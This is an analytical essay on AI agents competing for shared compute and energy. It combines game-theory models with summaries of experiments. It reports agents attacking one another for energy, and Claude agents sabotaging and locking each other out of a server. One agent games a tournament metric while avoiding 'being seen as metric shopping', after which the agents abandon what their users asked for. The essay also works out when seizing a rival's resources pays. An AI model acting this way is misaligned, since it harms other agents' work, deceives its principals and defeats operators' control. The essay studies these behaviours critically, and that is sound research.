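Their experiment gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kWh, half full at the start. Each agent needed 10 kWh every night and had 7.25 kWh of its own to put towards it, so the group wanted 11 kWh from the reserve. During the day, the reserve regrew by

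growth = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is the amount in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* sets the speed. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4. The experimenters set *r* so that this maximum was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, and kept demand the same.

The reserve shrinks faster as it empties. At the slowest growth setting, a half-full reserve loses 1.83 kWh a round if the agents together draw 11 kWh and put nothing back. At 15 kWh, growth has slowed to 6.9 kWh a round and the reserve loses 4.1 kWh. The agents could avoid this with a small change, because 1.83 kWh is less than 5 percent of what the group used each night. They could switch off part of their demand or contribute some of their own daytime energy to the reserve.

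The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. It mentioned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see how much the others had drawn. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, with ten runs per setting and 24 rounds per run. The researchers measured how far the reserve was, on average, below half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. A score of zero means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and 0.4 means it was 40 percent below on average.

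| | Growth up to 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated: selfish, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated: selfish, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as they used it, and depleted it when it couldn't. At the slowest regrowth setting, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents protected their service early on but lost it later, when the empty reserve forced them to buy energy from the utility company. At least 93 percent of these purchases came in the second half of the run.

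The last two rows of the table, which show what purely selfish agents would do if they optimised their own service, help to explain why. The discount factor is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. At 0.95, a benefit ten rounds away counts for about 60 percent of a benefit now, and selfish agents preserve the reserve. At 0.90, it counts for 35 percent, and they drain the reserve almost exactly as Grok-4.3 did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the overuse, because patient selfish agents would have preserved the reserve.

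This doesn't mean that Grok-4.3 has a discount factor of 0.90, because poor planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows would produce the same pattern, and the calculation only considers agents that stick to fixed proportions for every choice. If poor planning were the cause, more reasoning might fix it. At the slowest setting, extra reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two models.

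Agents in this experiment could also survive running out, since they could always buy from the utility company. The result is therefore evidence about overuse in general, but only weak evidence about agents that need the pool to survive.

### Fewer jobs, mixed results

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made survival depend on compute itself. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, spent energy on every token they generated. The cost was

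energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions)

so 1,000 tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion one 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent donated some. In the competitive version, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version it was to maximise the group's. Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times for 30 rounds, and repeated this for several variations of the game.

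Hansen and colleagues cut the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 a round to create scarcity, expecting the agents to struggle. In the competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds, as before. Of the two larger models, Qwen3-8B lasted 9.2 rounds on average, down from 14.0, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7.2, up from 5.2. In the cooperative version, two of the small models earned more energy per unit spent than they had with 12 jobs. The researchers tentatively suggest that a shorter list of jobs took less thought to choose from. One of those two models, Qwen3.5-4B, spent 42 units a round on deciding what to do, down from 74.

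This kind of scarcity is milder than an emptying battery because new jobs appeared every round, so taking one did not reduce the number available later. The problem was congestion, which increased in the competitive version. Agents chose the same job as another agent an average of 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8. With five runs per setting and large differences between runs, small changes in these averages mean little.

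Agents told to help the group sometimes harmed themselves by doing so. With 12 jobs, Gemma4-E4B never shut down in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, it spent 29 percent of its turns donating and shut down in two of the five runs. Most donations went to the two larger models, which kept spending more than they earned, so the donations didn't benefit the group's energy either. When Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units to spoil a job for everyone, only one agent did so, four times. In some Sugarscape-style worlds, where agents roam a grid looking for food, they have attacked each other. But in Hansen and colleagues' experiment, sabotage used up a turn in which the agent could have earned energy, so avoiding it was usually also in the agent's own interest.

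### Ostrom's conditions

People often manage shared resources well without a central owner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed what the successful ones had in common:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions.
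- Most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors who are users themselves, or answer to the users, keep watch.
- Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users have cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups sit within bigger ones.

Users can hardly write or change rules without communicating, although communication isn't a separate item on this list. Experiments with AI agents have covered some of the items.

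Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of communication by removing the round in which agents recommended actions to each other. Without it, the number of times agents picked the same job rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run in the competitive version and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative one. However, talking used tokens, the scarce resource, and most agents survived longer without it. In the competitive version, Qwen3-8B lasted 27.2 rounds when it couldn't talk and only 14.0 when it could.

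Communication may also make no difference. In Mohammadi and Yavari's scarce condition, agents running Llama 3.3 70B sent 22 messages per run, and a third of the agents still shut down. The test was somewhat biased against communication, because the prompt warned agents against "endless negotiation" and encouraged them to act.

The evidence on monitoring is weaker. Agents in GovSim are normally told what every agent took, while the agents sharing the energy reserve could see only how much was left. But the two games differ in so many other ways that comparing them doesn't show how much monitoring matters.

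Sanctions are also a burden on the agents that impose them. Borah describes a 2025 experiment called SanctSim, in which agents could punish others by giving up some of their own payoff. Models built for reasoning tended to opt out of punishing and to free-ride, which left themselves and the group worse off. Opting out makes sense for a selfish agent because punishment is itself a common good. Every agent benefits if the overuser stops, and each would prefer that another agent do the punishing.

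*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can write their own rules. It used a version of GovSim in which five agents each need 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total. An agent that catches less has to make up the difference from its savings, and starves if it can't. The agents could propose laws, written as short programs, that could limit catches, fine agents, move savings around or expel a member. A law took effect if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached round 12 without anyone starving.

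| Final sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 units, after an early surplus | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 units | 0% | 2.5% |

Even with plenty of fish and newer models, almost half of the groups without laws failed. Laws seemed to help in this condition, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the two harder conditions, laws made almost no difference.

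In the hardest condition, as in the battery problem, the shared resource can't sustain every agent. A sustainable catch of 28 units feeds four agents at 7 units each, but there are five. If all five keep taking 7 each from a lake that can hold only 56, the stock falls to 42, then to 14, which is too little to feed them all in the third round. Unless the agents have savings, one of them has to leave or they will all eventually starve.

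The agents understood this well enough to propose expelling members, but they rarely voted for it. Across all three conditions, bills whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 1.6 percent of the time. Most such bills in the hardest condition tried to remove two or more members at once, more than the arithmetic required. The wording of the ballot also mattered a great deal. Rehm tested one law, varying only when it would expel someone. Approval was 8.3 percent when the ballot named the victim, and 54.7 percent when the expulsion was to come later and the ballot named nobody, even though most voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations.

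Two changes each raised the success rate in the hardest condition from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, all eleven successful groups survived by losing members. When the group instead started with 100 units in a common treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, and proposals to expel someone almost disappeared.

One of Ostrom's conditions, that it be clear who may draw on the pool, looks especially hard for AI agents to meet. Experimenters meet it by fixing the number of users before a game begins, but on real machines an agent can start copies of itself, and each copy adds to the demand. A group that limits each member's use can still exhaust the pool if it doesn't also limit the number of members.

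### From simulated survival to real compute

These games show what models do when a prompt tells them that survival matters. Mohammadi and Yavari's prompt made survival the agent's primary goal, so their results can't show that the models already had a survival instinct. A prompt can also easily change such a goal. In Rehm's game, when there wasn't enough fish for everyone, 34 percent of agents voted for their own removal. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change their results substantially, and that the survival metaphor can make AI systems seem more like living things than they are.

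The stakes were also invented, since no hospital lost power and no model lost anything by shutting down. A model that recognises this may treat tapping the forbidden grid as a move in a game and do it more often than it would in real life. Or it may notice that the prompt labels one option a "major ethical violation", infer that its ethics are being tested, and behave better than usual. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these cases, so the tapping rates could overestimate or underestimate real behaviour.

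The games were also short, lasting 12 to 30 rounds. An agent that knows when the game will end, as Mohammadi and Yavari's agents did, has no reason to leave anything in the pool after the last round. Real agents may share machines for thousands of steps with no fixed end, which gives them more time to benefit from restraint. This objection applies less to the energy reserve experiment, where the agents did not know when the run would end and usually emptied the reserve well before it did.

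Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model, and nearly all the models were small or are now old. The strongest models of 2026 might plan better, but they might also be better at taking more than their share without provoking the others. Few studies have included agents from rival developers, which might trust each other less than copies do.

Real agents can also ask the person running them to add memory, raise a token limit or restart whatever stopped, which none of the simulated agents could do. But agents can overuse a shared system without being told that their survival is at stake. Those that flooded the queue in Anthropic's experiment had only ordinary work to do.

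## Withholding and seizing resources that another agent needs

Agents that draw on a common pool harm each other only indirectly, by leaving less in it. When each agent holds something the other needs, either can harm the other directly by refusing to supply it. Suppose agent A has spare memory, agent B has spare processor time, and each needs some of both to do its work. In every round, each decides whether to supply the other. Supplying costs an agent 1 unit of its own work and is worth 3 units to the agent that receives it (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

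| | B supplies | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A supplies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the earlier example of two agents holding spare memory, but with every payoff 1 lower. An agent always gets 1 more by withholding, so in a single round both withhold and each gets 0.

### The threat to end the exchange

Agents that meet repeatedly can do better, because each can make its future supply depend on what the other does now. The simplest such policy is to supply until the other agent withholds, and then never supply it again. Suppose both agents follow this policy, and let δ be their discount factor. An agent that keeps supplying gets 2 in every round, which is worth

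2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

An agent that withholds gets 3 in this round and nothing afterwards. Supplying in every round is worth 2 / (1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least one third. This threshold equals what the supplier loses divided by what the receiver gains, so an exchange is easiest to sustain when each agent gives up something it hardly needs.

The discount factor depends on the chance of meeting again as well as on patience. If A values the next round at 0.9 of this one and is sure to meet B again, the exchange is worth 2 / 0.1 = 20, far more than the 3 from withholding. If they have only a 0.3 chance of meeting again, the discount factor is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the exchange is worth 2.74. Withholding is then better, and because both agents can work this out, neither supplies even in the first round. A scheduler that moves agents to different machines after every task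 could therefore stop two agents from cooperating without making them less patient.

The threat is also weaker if partners are easy to replace. Suppose an agent that has cheated one partner can find another and get 1.5 a round from the new exchange, after accounting for the search. Losing the old partner now lowers its payoff by only 0.5 a round, so the discount factor must be at least two thirds to sustain supply. If new partners are just as good and take no effort to find, no discount factor is high enough. AI agents could easily be in this position when operators run many interchangeable copies, unless an agent can find out how a stranger treated its previous partners.

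Ending the exchange for good is a harsh response if an agent can't tell a refusal from an outage, because a single crash on A's machine would end it permanently for both agents. They could instead agree to stop for a set number of rounds and then resume, but this milder penalty works only if the agents are more patient. A one-round stop requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and a two-round stop requires at least about 0.37.

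### Known last rounds

These calculations assume that the agents never know which round is the last. Suppose A and B know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has a future exchange to lose, so both withhold. Since both will withhold in round ten whatever happens in round nine, withholding in round nine brings no later penalty, and both withhold then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they never exchange anything. An agent with a fixed budget of hours or tokens may know quite precisely when its last round will be.

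The argument requires each agent to be certain that the other reasons this way, which is a strong assumption. If A thinks B is 50% likely to return a favour in the last round, then by supplying B in the round before, A gives up 1 and gains 1.5 on average. A should then supply B at least until the last round.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic presents this as an example of conformity among similar agents. Agents that had worked backwards from a final round might behave the same way, but conformity would produce this pattern without that reasoning.

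### Taking the partner's stock

So far, an agent that withholds loses its partner's help but gains nothing else. Withholding is more tempting if it destroys the partner and lets the agent take the partner's stock, which has value *K*. The agent then gets 3 from its partner's last delivery plus *K*, but gives up an exchange worth 2 / (1 − δ). At a discount factor δ of 0.9, the exchange is worth 20, so seizing the stock is better only if *K* is more than 17, the value of over eight rounds of peaceful exchange.

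| Discount factor | Value of lasting exchange | Seizure pays if the stock is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | more than 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | more than 7 |
| 0.9 | 20 | more than 17 |
| 0.95 | 40 | more than 37 |

This calculation assumes that the partner delivers its own supply first and that a single refusal is then enough to destroy it. It also assumes that the seizure always works and uses up none of the attacker's resources, and that no third agent or human operator punishes or reverses it. It further assumes that the attacker cannot find a new partner and doesn't care about the current partner's work, and that the stock is a one-off gain, such as credits, rather than something that keeps producing.

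Dropping some of these assumptions makes seizure less attractive. Suppose the stock is worth 30, but an attempt may fail and leave the attacker with no stock and no partner. Seizure is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 57 percent. Real agents also work on machines whose owners can restore a deleted process and remove the agent that deleted it.

The assumption that seizure brings only a one-off gain matters more, and dropping it makes seizure more attractive. Suppose A takes over B's processors and can run them as well as B did. A now bears the cost of 1 that B used to bear, but no longer has to supply B, so it still gets 2 a round. In the round of the seizure it gets 3, which brings its total to 21, compared with 20 for peaceful exchange. A therefore gains even if B had no stock to seize. B was protected earlier because it could do something that A couldn't do for itself.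 An agent that only owns hardware is in a weaker position than one whose knowledge or access its partner can't copy.

Mutual dependence can protect both agents, since each would lose a valuable exchange by destroying the other. But the agent that is easier to replace has less protection. If A depends on B, but B can get what A provides from three other suppliers, B has little reason to keep A running.

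### Striking first

Two agents that both prefer peace may still fight if each fears that the other will attack. Suppose each has a stock worth 16 and the discount factor is 0.9. Attacking a peaceful partner is then worth 19, slightly less than the 20 from lasting exchange, so neither agent wants to do it. But an agent that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If it supplies instead, it loses 1 and gets nothing in return. If both attack, neither receives a delivery, but each has an even chance of taking the other's stock, which is worth 8 on average.

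| | B supplies | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A supplies** | 20, 20 | −1, 19 |
| **A attacks** | 19, −1 | 8, 8 |

This is a stag hunt, so both peace and war are equilibria. If A thinks B will attack with probability *p*, supplying is worth 20 − 21*p* to A and attacking is worth 19 − 11*p*, so attacking is better once *p* is above 10 percent. If each side had a stock of only 5, the threshold would be 77 percent. A large stock is therefore dangerous to its owner even when it isn't large enough to make an unprovoked attack worthwhile.

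Small doubts on both sides can add up. Say B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A is simply hostile, which is below the threshold, so B would keep supplying. But B also thinks there is a 6 percent chance that a peaceful A has misread something harmless B did, such as restarting a shared service, and been frightened into attacking. The total probability of an attack is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 10.7 percent, and B does better to attack first. A may be making the same calculation about B.

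A similar problem in international relations is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) analyse it in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, along with the role of misperception and the balance between offence and defence. An agent on a shared server may restrict access to its own files only to prevent accidents, but another agent could reasonably see this as preparation to lock it out.

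Better defences can remove the problem. Suppose each agent keeps a backup on another machine, so that a surprise attack leaves it with 12 instead of −1. Supplying is then worth 20 − 8*p*, which is more than 19 − 11*p* for every *p*. Neither agent needs to trust the other, because even an agent that expects an attack does better by not attacking. It should also help if attacks are slow or visible in advance, because the target then has time to respond. This is harder to ensure in software, where an agent with administrator rights can lock out another with a single command.

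### How much to spend on a fight

The example above gave each side an even chance if both attacked. In practice, an agent can usually improve its chances by putting more into the fight, and anything it spends this way is lost to useful work. Economists study this choice with a contest model, in which the chance of winning rises with one's share of the total fighting effort. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, the usual form is

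A's chance of winning = *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive greater effort is. If A puts in 60 units of effort and B puts in 40, A's chance of winning is 60 percent when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 3, and 98 percent when it is 10. When *m* is 1, the formula is the same as in Kelly's market for network capacity, with effort in place of money.

Suppose two equal agents fight over a stock worth 100, and *m* is 1. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 25 = 25. Each would get 50 if they split the stock without fighting. But if neither spent anything on fighting, either could take everything with a tiny effort. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that peace can therefore never be an equilibrium in this model, whatever *m* is. He calls this a crucial flaw, since peace does sometimes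 happen.

Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

In this model, an agent that spends nothing still keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. The parameter *k* measures how much an extra unit of effort matters. In Hirshleifer's example, *k* is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to both sides. Neither side gains by spending, so they share the prize peacefully. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and still 100 to the other, the first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but keeps 6.7 percent of the prize.

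Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit fights on open ground with full information, and the difference form to fit fights where the loser has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted. Both descriptions could apply to AI agents. If agents share a single server and one of them can revoke everyone else's access, a small advantage may decide the contest. Agents with backups on machines their rivals can't reach have a refuge, which by this reasoning makes peace more likely.

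### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that an agent with fewer resources often improves its position relative to the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger fraction of what it has into the fight. The richer agent gains ground only when fighting is decisive enough.

For example, suppose A has 100 units of compute and B has 60. Each divides its compute between useful work and fighting, and the winner takes the output of both. With *m* at 1, each uses 40 units for fighting in equilibrium, which is 40 percent of A's compute and 67 percent of B's. Together they produce 60 + 20 = 80 units of work, and each has an even chance of getting all of it, so each expects 40. Without the conflict, A would have had 100 and B 60, so fighting leaves both worse off and eliminates A's lead.

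B fights hard because A produces most of the output they are fighting over. If B moved 10 units from fighting to working, total output would rise from 80 to 90, but B's chance of winning it would fall from 50 to 43 percent, and its expected payoff would drop from 40 to 38.6. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all output can be seized. If A could protect most of its output, B would have less reason to fight. An agent that is bad at its assigned task but good at interfering with others also does better in this model than it would in a market.

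### When patience favours war

Patience helps keep the peace in the repeated exchange, but it can make fighting more likely if a fight removes a rival for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that fighting can bring long-term, compounding rewards, because the side that does better now will also be stronger later. In their account, two sides may go to war even if they understand each other perfectly.

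Suppose a machine yields 100 units of work in each of two periods, and two agents share it equally. Each spends 20 units per period guarding its half, which leaves it with 30. If they fight in the first period, after both have spent their 20 units on guarding, the damage reduces output to 90 in both periods. Each agent has an even chance of winning, and the loser is permanently eliminated. Fighting gives each agent an expected 0.5 × 90 − 20 = 25 units in the first period, compared with 30 under peace. In the second period, the winner gets all 90 units and needs no guards, so each agent can expect 45. If the agents value a unit in the second period at δ times a unit in the first, peace is worth 30 + 30δ and war is worth 25 + 45δ. War is better when δ is above one third. When δ is 0.9, war is worth 65.5 and peace is worth 57.

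With these numbers, the discount factor above which the agents go to war happens to be the one above which the earlier pair could sustain exchange. A patient agent loses more than an impatient one by destroying a trading partner, which supplies something in every future round, but gains more by destroying a rival that only takes half the machine and has to be guarded against. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this kind of model in a laboratory experiment and found, as they had predicted, that open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

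Agents that expect to share machines for a long time may therefore be no safer than agents that meet once. Much depends on whether they trade with each other or only compete, and on whether defeat is permanent. If an operator can restart the loser from a saved copy, the winner's advantage is temporary, so agents have less reason to fight.

### Fighting from below subsistence

An agent below its subsistence level may have reason to start a fight that it will probably lose. Suppose A needs 10 units of energy to last until the next delivery and has only 6. It can attack B, with a 25 percent chance of taking 8 units and a 75 percent chance of losing everything. On average the attack leaves A with 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 units, which is less than it has now. But A is certain to shut down if it does nothing, so if it cares only about surviving, it should attack for the 25 percent chance.

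If A had 11 units, the same attack would reduce its chance of survival from 100 percent to 25 percent, so A should leave B alone. A small change in resources around the subsistence level can therefore reverse an agent's best choice. Unlike the poorer side in Hirshleifer's model, an agent below subsistence doesn't need to expect a reasonable share of the winnings to justify an attack, because the resources it risks are already too few to keep it alive.

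Better-off agents should take this into account. If B has 18 units and also needs only 10, it can spare 4 units for A, which removes A's reason to attack. A gift of 3 would be worse than no gift, because A would still be short and would have more energy to fight with. B could also respond to A's desperation with the kind of pre-emptive strike described above, even if A would never have attacked.

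The reasoning fails if losing the fight is worse for A than shutting down quietly. For example, an operator might delete an agent that attacked others but resume one that ran out of compute. The reasoning is also weak for an agent that can resume later or leave its work to a successor.

### Attacks and sharing in a starving world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents in a Sugarscape-style world. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and died if it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, attack other agents to take theirs, or reproduce. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

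In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the world contained no more. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared with the ordinary prompt, and with an added sentence describing the model as a player in a simulation game. The last column comes from a separate test in which an agent's instructions were to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison.

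| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
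| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Scarcity seems to have made GPT-4o more aggressive. In a larger world with up to 60 agents, where energy regrew, agents running on GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. In the world where energy was scarce, they attacked in most trials and never shared. One told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

This is roughly what the seizure calculation predicts for an agent that wants to keep going. The two agents had nothing to trade, so each gained little from keeping the other alive and could gain up to 20 units of energy by killing it. An attack could not save the winner in the long run, because there was no other energy to find. But agents could see only a small part of the grid, and 20 more units would allow ten more moves of searching. Many pairs instead searched together until both ran out of energy.

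Masumori and Ikegami's results are hard to reconcile with their conclusions that these models have genuine survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always followed the order to cross the poison, so a strong survival instinct doesn't seem to explain its attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but mostly refused to enter the poison. As for size, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and with the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

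The samples also appear to be very small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and in one of six when told that it was a game. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected real survival instincts rather than strategic play, but it could equally mean that the model's behaviour in such scenes depends on slight changes of wording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their text and table differ on which prompt stopped the attacks.

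### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents fought even though nothing threatened their survival. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had instructions to use a different programming language. At the start, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

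All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's access to the server, and disguised their software so that the others would leave it alone. Some set up software that repeated the sabotage automatically.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to participate further, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was runs that never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

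The agents' instructions caused the conflict. Only one version of the program could be in service, so more memory or processor time would not have let all three agents succeed. None of them needed to defeat the others to keep running, and nothing in the set-up rewarded survival. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would fight for compute they needed to stay alive, but it does show that they can start sabotaging each other without that motive. According to Anthropic, behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test.

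The early stages look a lot like a security dilemma. Each agent saw its work disappear and inferred that the others were hostile, when they were only following their own orders. The agents that made peace often did so by working this out. They explained what they had been told to do, removed their sabotage, apologised and asked for a human to decide. Better information could end this conflict because it arose from a misunderstanding, unlike the conflict in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model.

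Repeated exchange explains little here, because the agents supplied nothing that the others needed. Anthropic suspects that success depends on whether a model considers how others see the situation, and whether it has the judgment to stop and defer to a human when its instructions conflict. Greater capability did not always make agents more peaceful. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

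The 98 percent figure describes three copies of one model. Agents from different developers, or agents that really would shut down if they gave way, might find it harder to reach a truce.

A truce among agents can also be bad for the people they work for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded gracefully, abandoning what their own users had asked them to do.

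## Bargaining over compute and keeping the bargain

Fighting wastes compute, so two agents that expect a fight can usually both do better by agreeing on a split beforehand. They have to settle who gets how much, and each needs a reason to believe that the other will keep the agreement.

### Splitting what a fight would waste

Say A and B both want the same 100 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. If they fight, A can expect to get 30 hours and B 10, and the fight wastes the other 60. The amounts they expect from fighting are their fallbacks, which economists together call the disagreement point. Neither agent would accept less than its fallback, so they could agree on any split that gives A between 30 and 90 hours and B the rest.

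In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such splits. It picks the one that maximises the product of what the two agents gain over their fallbacks:

(A's hours − 30) × (B's hours − 10)

The product is largest when A gets 60 hours and B gets 40. Each then gains 30 hours, for a product of 900, compared with 20 × 40 = 800 for an even split. Each agent gets its fallback plus half of the 60 hours that the deal saves.

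Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other split can make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Agents in identical positions must get the same. The result can't depend on the units used to measure each agent's satisfaction. Removing a split that the agents wouldn't have chosen anyway can't change their choice. None of these conditions concerns need, and A gets more only because A would do better in a fight.

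The savings are split equally in this example because each extra hour is worth the same to an agent. Suppose instead that both fallbacks are zero, and that B's satisfaction rises with the square root of its hours, so the first few matter most. Nash's rule then gives A 67 hours and B 33. B would lose a lot if the talks failed and gain little from extra hours, so it settles for less.

### What a threat is worth

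When the hours are equally valuable, A's share of the 100 is

50 + (A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

A can therefore get more by improving its own fallback or by worsening B's. If A finds a way to leave B with nothing after a fight, the split moves from 60–40 to 65–35, although no fight takes place. Such a threat can help A even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. If it would lower A's fallback from 30 hours to 25 and B's to 0, A gets 62.5 hours, which is still more than the original 60.

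This gives both agents a reason to use compute on threats. Suppose either can use 4 hours of compute to build a tool that would lower the other's fallback by 10. If only A builds one, A's share rises to 65, which leaves it with 61 after subtracting those 4 hours. If only B builds one, B's share rises to 45, which leaves it with 41. But if both build one, the threats cancel out, the split returns to 60–40, and each agent has wasted 4 hours. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if the agents never fight.

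### What impatience costs

Nash's rule doesn't specify how the agents arrive at the split. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which they take turns making offers. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each agent has a discount factor below 1, so it values the same share less the later they agree.

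Let the two agents bargain over the 60 hours that a deal would save. Call the fraction A gets when it makes the offer *a*, and the fraction B gets when it makes the offer *b*. Each agent offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as waiting a round:

1 − *a* = δ_B × *b*

1 − *b* = δ_A × *a*

Here δ_A and δ_B are the two discount factors. Solving the equations gives A, if it makes the first offer, a fraction

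*a* = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's part of the 60 hours | B's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 41.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 20.7 | 39.3 |

B loses about ten hours if A becomes slightly more patient. In all of these cases, the agents can work this out in advance, so B accepts the first offer and there is no delay. B gets less only because waiting would hurt it more. An agent might be impatient because its deadline is close, or because it will fall below its subsistence level if the talks take too long.

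When agents are equally patient, the one that makes the first offer gets a slightly larger share of the 60 hours. This advantage disappears as the time between offers shrinks, and the split then matches the one under Nash's rule. Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so it should matter very little who goes first.

Rubinstein's game also limits the effect of threats. Suppose the agents bargain over all 100 hours and are equally patient, so each expects about 50. If A threatens to break off talks and fight, B can ignore the threat because A would get only 30 by fighting. The hours they would get by fighting, 30 for A and 10 for B, affect the split only if the agents are already fighting while they talk, or if a refused offer could set off a fight that neither of them chose.

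### When there is not enough for both

All this assumes that at least one deal is better for both agents than fighting. But suppose A shuts down if it gets less than 50 hours, and B if it gets less than 60. Together they need 110, so any split of 100 leaves at least one short, and a few extra hours are useless to an agent that will shut down anyway.

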